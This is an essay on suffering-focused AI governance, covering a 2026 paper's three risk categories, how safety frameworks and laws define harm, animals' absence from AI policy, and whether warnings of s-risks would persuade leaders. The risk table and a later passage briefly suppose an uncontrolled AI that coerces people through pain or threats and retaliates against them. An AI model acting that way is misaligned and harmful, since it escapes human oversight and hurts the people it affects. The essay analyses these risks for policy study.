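In July 2026 Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran, in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argued that policymakers have largely overlooked suffering. Leighton runs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, a campaign group. They divide the danger into three categories:

| Category | Examples they give |
|---|---|
| Humans misuse AI | Surveillance and repression, autonomous weapons, addictive products, more efficient factory farms |
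| An uncontrolled AI is misaligned | Using people as resources, inflicting pain to make them obey, retaliation |
| An uncontrolled AI has flawed human values | Locking in today's treatment of animals, spreading wildlife, creating digital minds that suffer |

The third category is the most distinctive because alignment doesn't remove it. An AI that faithfully adopted the values of an average consumer in 2026 might keep factory farming going for as long as it stayed in power. Leighton and Veldran also count the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life as a danger from misaligned AI, so they evidently don't see extinction as an acceptable way to end suffering.

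The paper recommends that policymakers and developers prioritise preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and pursue international cooperation based on compassionate values. Assessing the effects on suffering would change the most in practice, because it would give companies something specific to report. But it requires a measure of suffering, which nobody has for digital minds and which remains disputed for animals. Human control would keep open the chance that people's values improve, but it wouldn't stop people from misusing AI, which is the first category on the list.

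Many of the dangers in the table would also fall far short of an s-risk. Unemployment and addictive products cause misery, but not more than all the suffering in Earth's history. Including them makes the proposal easier for governments to use now and partly answers the criticism in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that extreme stories about the distant future weaken AI governance.

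The Center for Reducing Suffering wants to establish "suffering-focused AI governance" as a field of research. Researchers would compare problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. They would also study whether existing policies reduce suffering and how to change those that don't. Most of these policies have other purposes, such as national security or economic stability. Rules on military AI, for instance, might cover the number of deaths but not what happens to prisoners.

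The Center for Reducing Suffering doesn't insist that its supporters all work on AI. Its *Should suffering reducers focus on AI?* finds serious arguments on both sides, because AI could matter enormously but its effects are very hard to predict. It suggests building a community of researchers as a middle course that could be useful however AI develops. This is a modest demand given the stakes, and it fits the evidence better than a detailed programme would.

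Governments could adopt such policies without accepting a suffering-focused morality. Knutsson and Vinding describe views in which reducing suffering should be the main aim of public policy, but individuals are freer to pursue other things in private life. A health minister, for example, can put pain relief before entertainment without believing that entertainment is worthless.

### What do laws and safety frameworks count as harm?

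The best-known rules define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and the cost of damage. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Torture could count as serious injury under either definition. But neither definition includes how long people suffer, and a program can't die or be injured in the sense meant here.

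The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions non-human welfare as an example of a systemic risk, but does not include it among the four risks that every signatory has to assess. Since 2025 Anthropic has also published assessments of whether its models might have welfare, but its thresholds for dangerous capabilities do not cover welfare.

Animals are mostly missing from international agreements on AI. Stewart and Ronen Bar analyzed frameworks from intergovernmental bodies, and Stewart describes the results in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*. The frameworks that mentioned animals at all usually treated them as a resource or as part of an ecosystem. Among national documents, Stewart knows of one exception, Serbia's 2023 ethical guidelines, which say that AI should develop in harmony with the well-being of animals as well as humans. He calls this reference vague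 and minimal.

Stewart wants the EU to amend its AI Act to include animals in mandatory risk assessments and ban AI systems that directly inflict suffering on them. This would bring the Act into line with the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which already requires policies on technological development to pay full regard to animals' welfare as sentient beings. The changes would help chickens long before anyone settled whether computers can suffer, and regulators might learn from applying them how to assess suffering in beings that can't report it.

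### Would talk of suffering persuade leaders?

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that campaigners should warn of endless suffering rather than extinction, because warnings of extinction have failed. In its account, leaders have grown used to threats of annihilation and treat the power to destroy the world as something to seize before a rival does, but a future of endless pain offers the winner nothing. It adds that ageing leaders who hope AI will let them live forever would risk doing so in agony. Its historical example is the fear of hell, which led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and join crusades.

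That example is weaker than it seems because medieval nobles already believed in hell, and the Church told them how to avoid it. Most leaders today have no comparable belief about AI, and reading a vivid description doesn't give them one.

Readers of the post raised similar doubts. One doubted that leaders ignore the warnings because they find the death of their children and grandchildren too mild a threat. The reader also said that s-risks are more speculative than extinction, and that comparing them to hell makes them easier to dismiss as religious apocalypse thinking in scientific language. The post's author replied that the audience has to include the Trump administration, and that a connection to religion might help there.

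Both could be right about different audiences. A religious politician might take the comparison seriously, while a security official might stop listening. Leighton has the same worry about his own cause, and asks in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* how to talk about compassion in a security briefing "without getting laughed out of the building". Warnings of extinction have a credibility problem too. Krueger told the Canadian committee that people read them as a publicity stunt.

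In the discussion, a reader offered a rival explanation for what gets attention, suggesting that campaigns against AI's water use have spread widely because the harm is measurable, is happening now and concerns something people already worried about. If so, a documented case of an AI using threats to control people would probably be a better place to start than hell or extinction. The post itself recommends that regulators treat such behaviour as a failure in its own right.

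Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares warnings about extinction with warnings about suffering, and the post doesn't cite one. *Crying wolf*, a working paper by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, comes closest. Its ten studies, with 5,342 participants, examine how warning about large risks can damage the warner's reputation. A direct test would give similar groups of officials a briefing on extinction, a briefing on suffering or no briefing, then ask which policies they support and how much they trust the author. Officials are hard to recruit, and testing members of the public instead might give different results.

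A message about hell can also harm the people who believe it. The post includes a warning that fear of s-risks is no reason for readers to end their lives. A test of the message's effect on leaders should therefore also measure distress among everyone else who hears it.
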